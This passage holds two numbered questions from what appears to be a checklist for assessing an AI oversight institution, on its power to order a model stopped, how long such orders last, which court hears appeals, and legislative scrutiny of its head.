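8. Who can order a model to stop, how soon does the order lapse, and which court would hear the developer?
9. Has a legislative committee questioned its head about a particular recommendation in the past year? Questions about the budget alone don't count.
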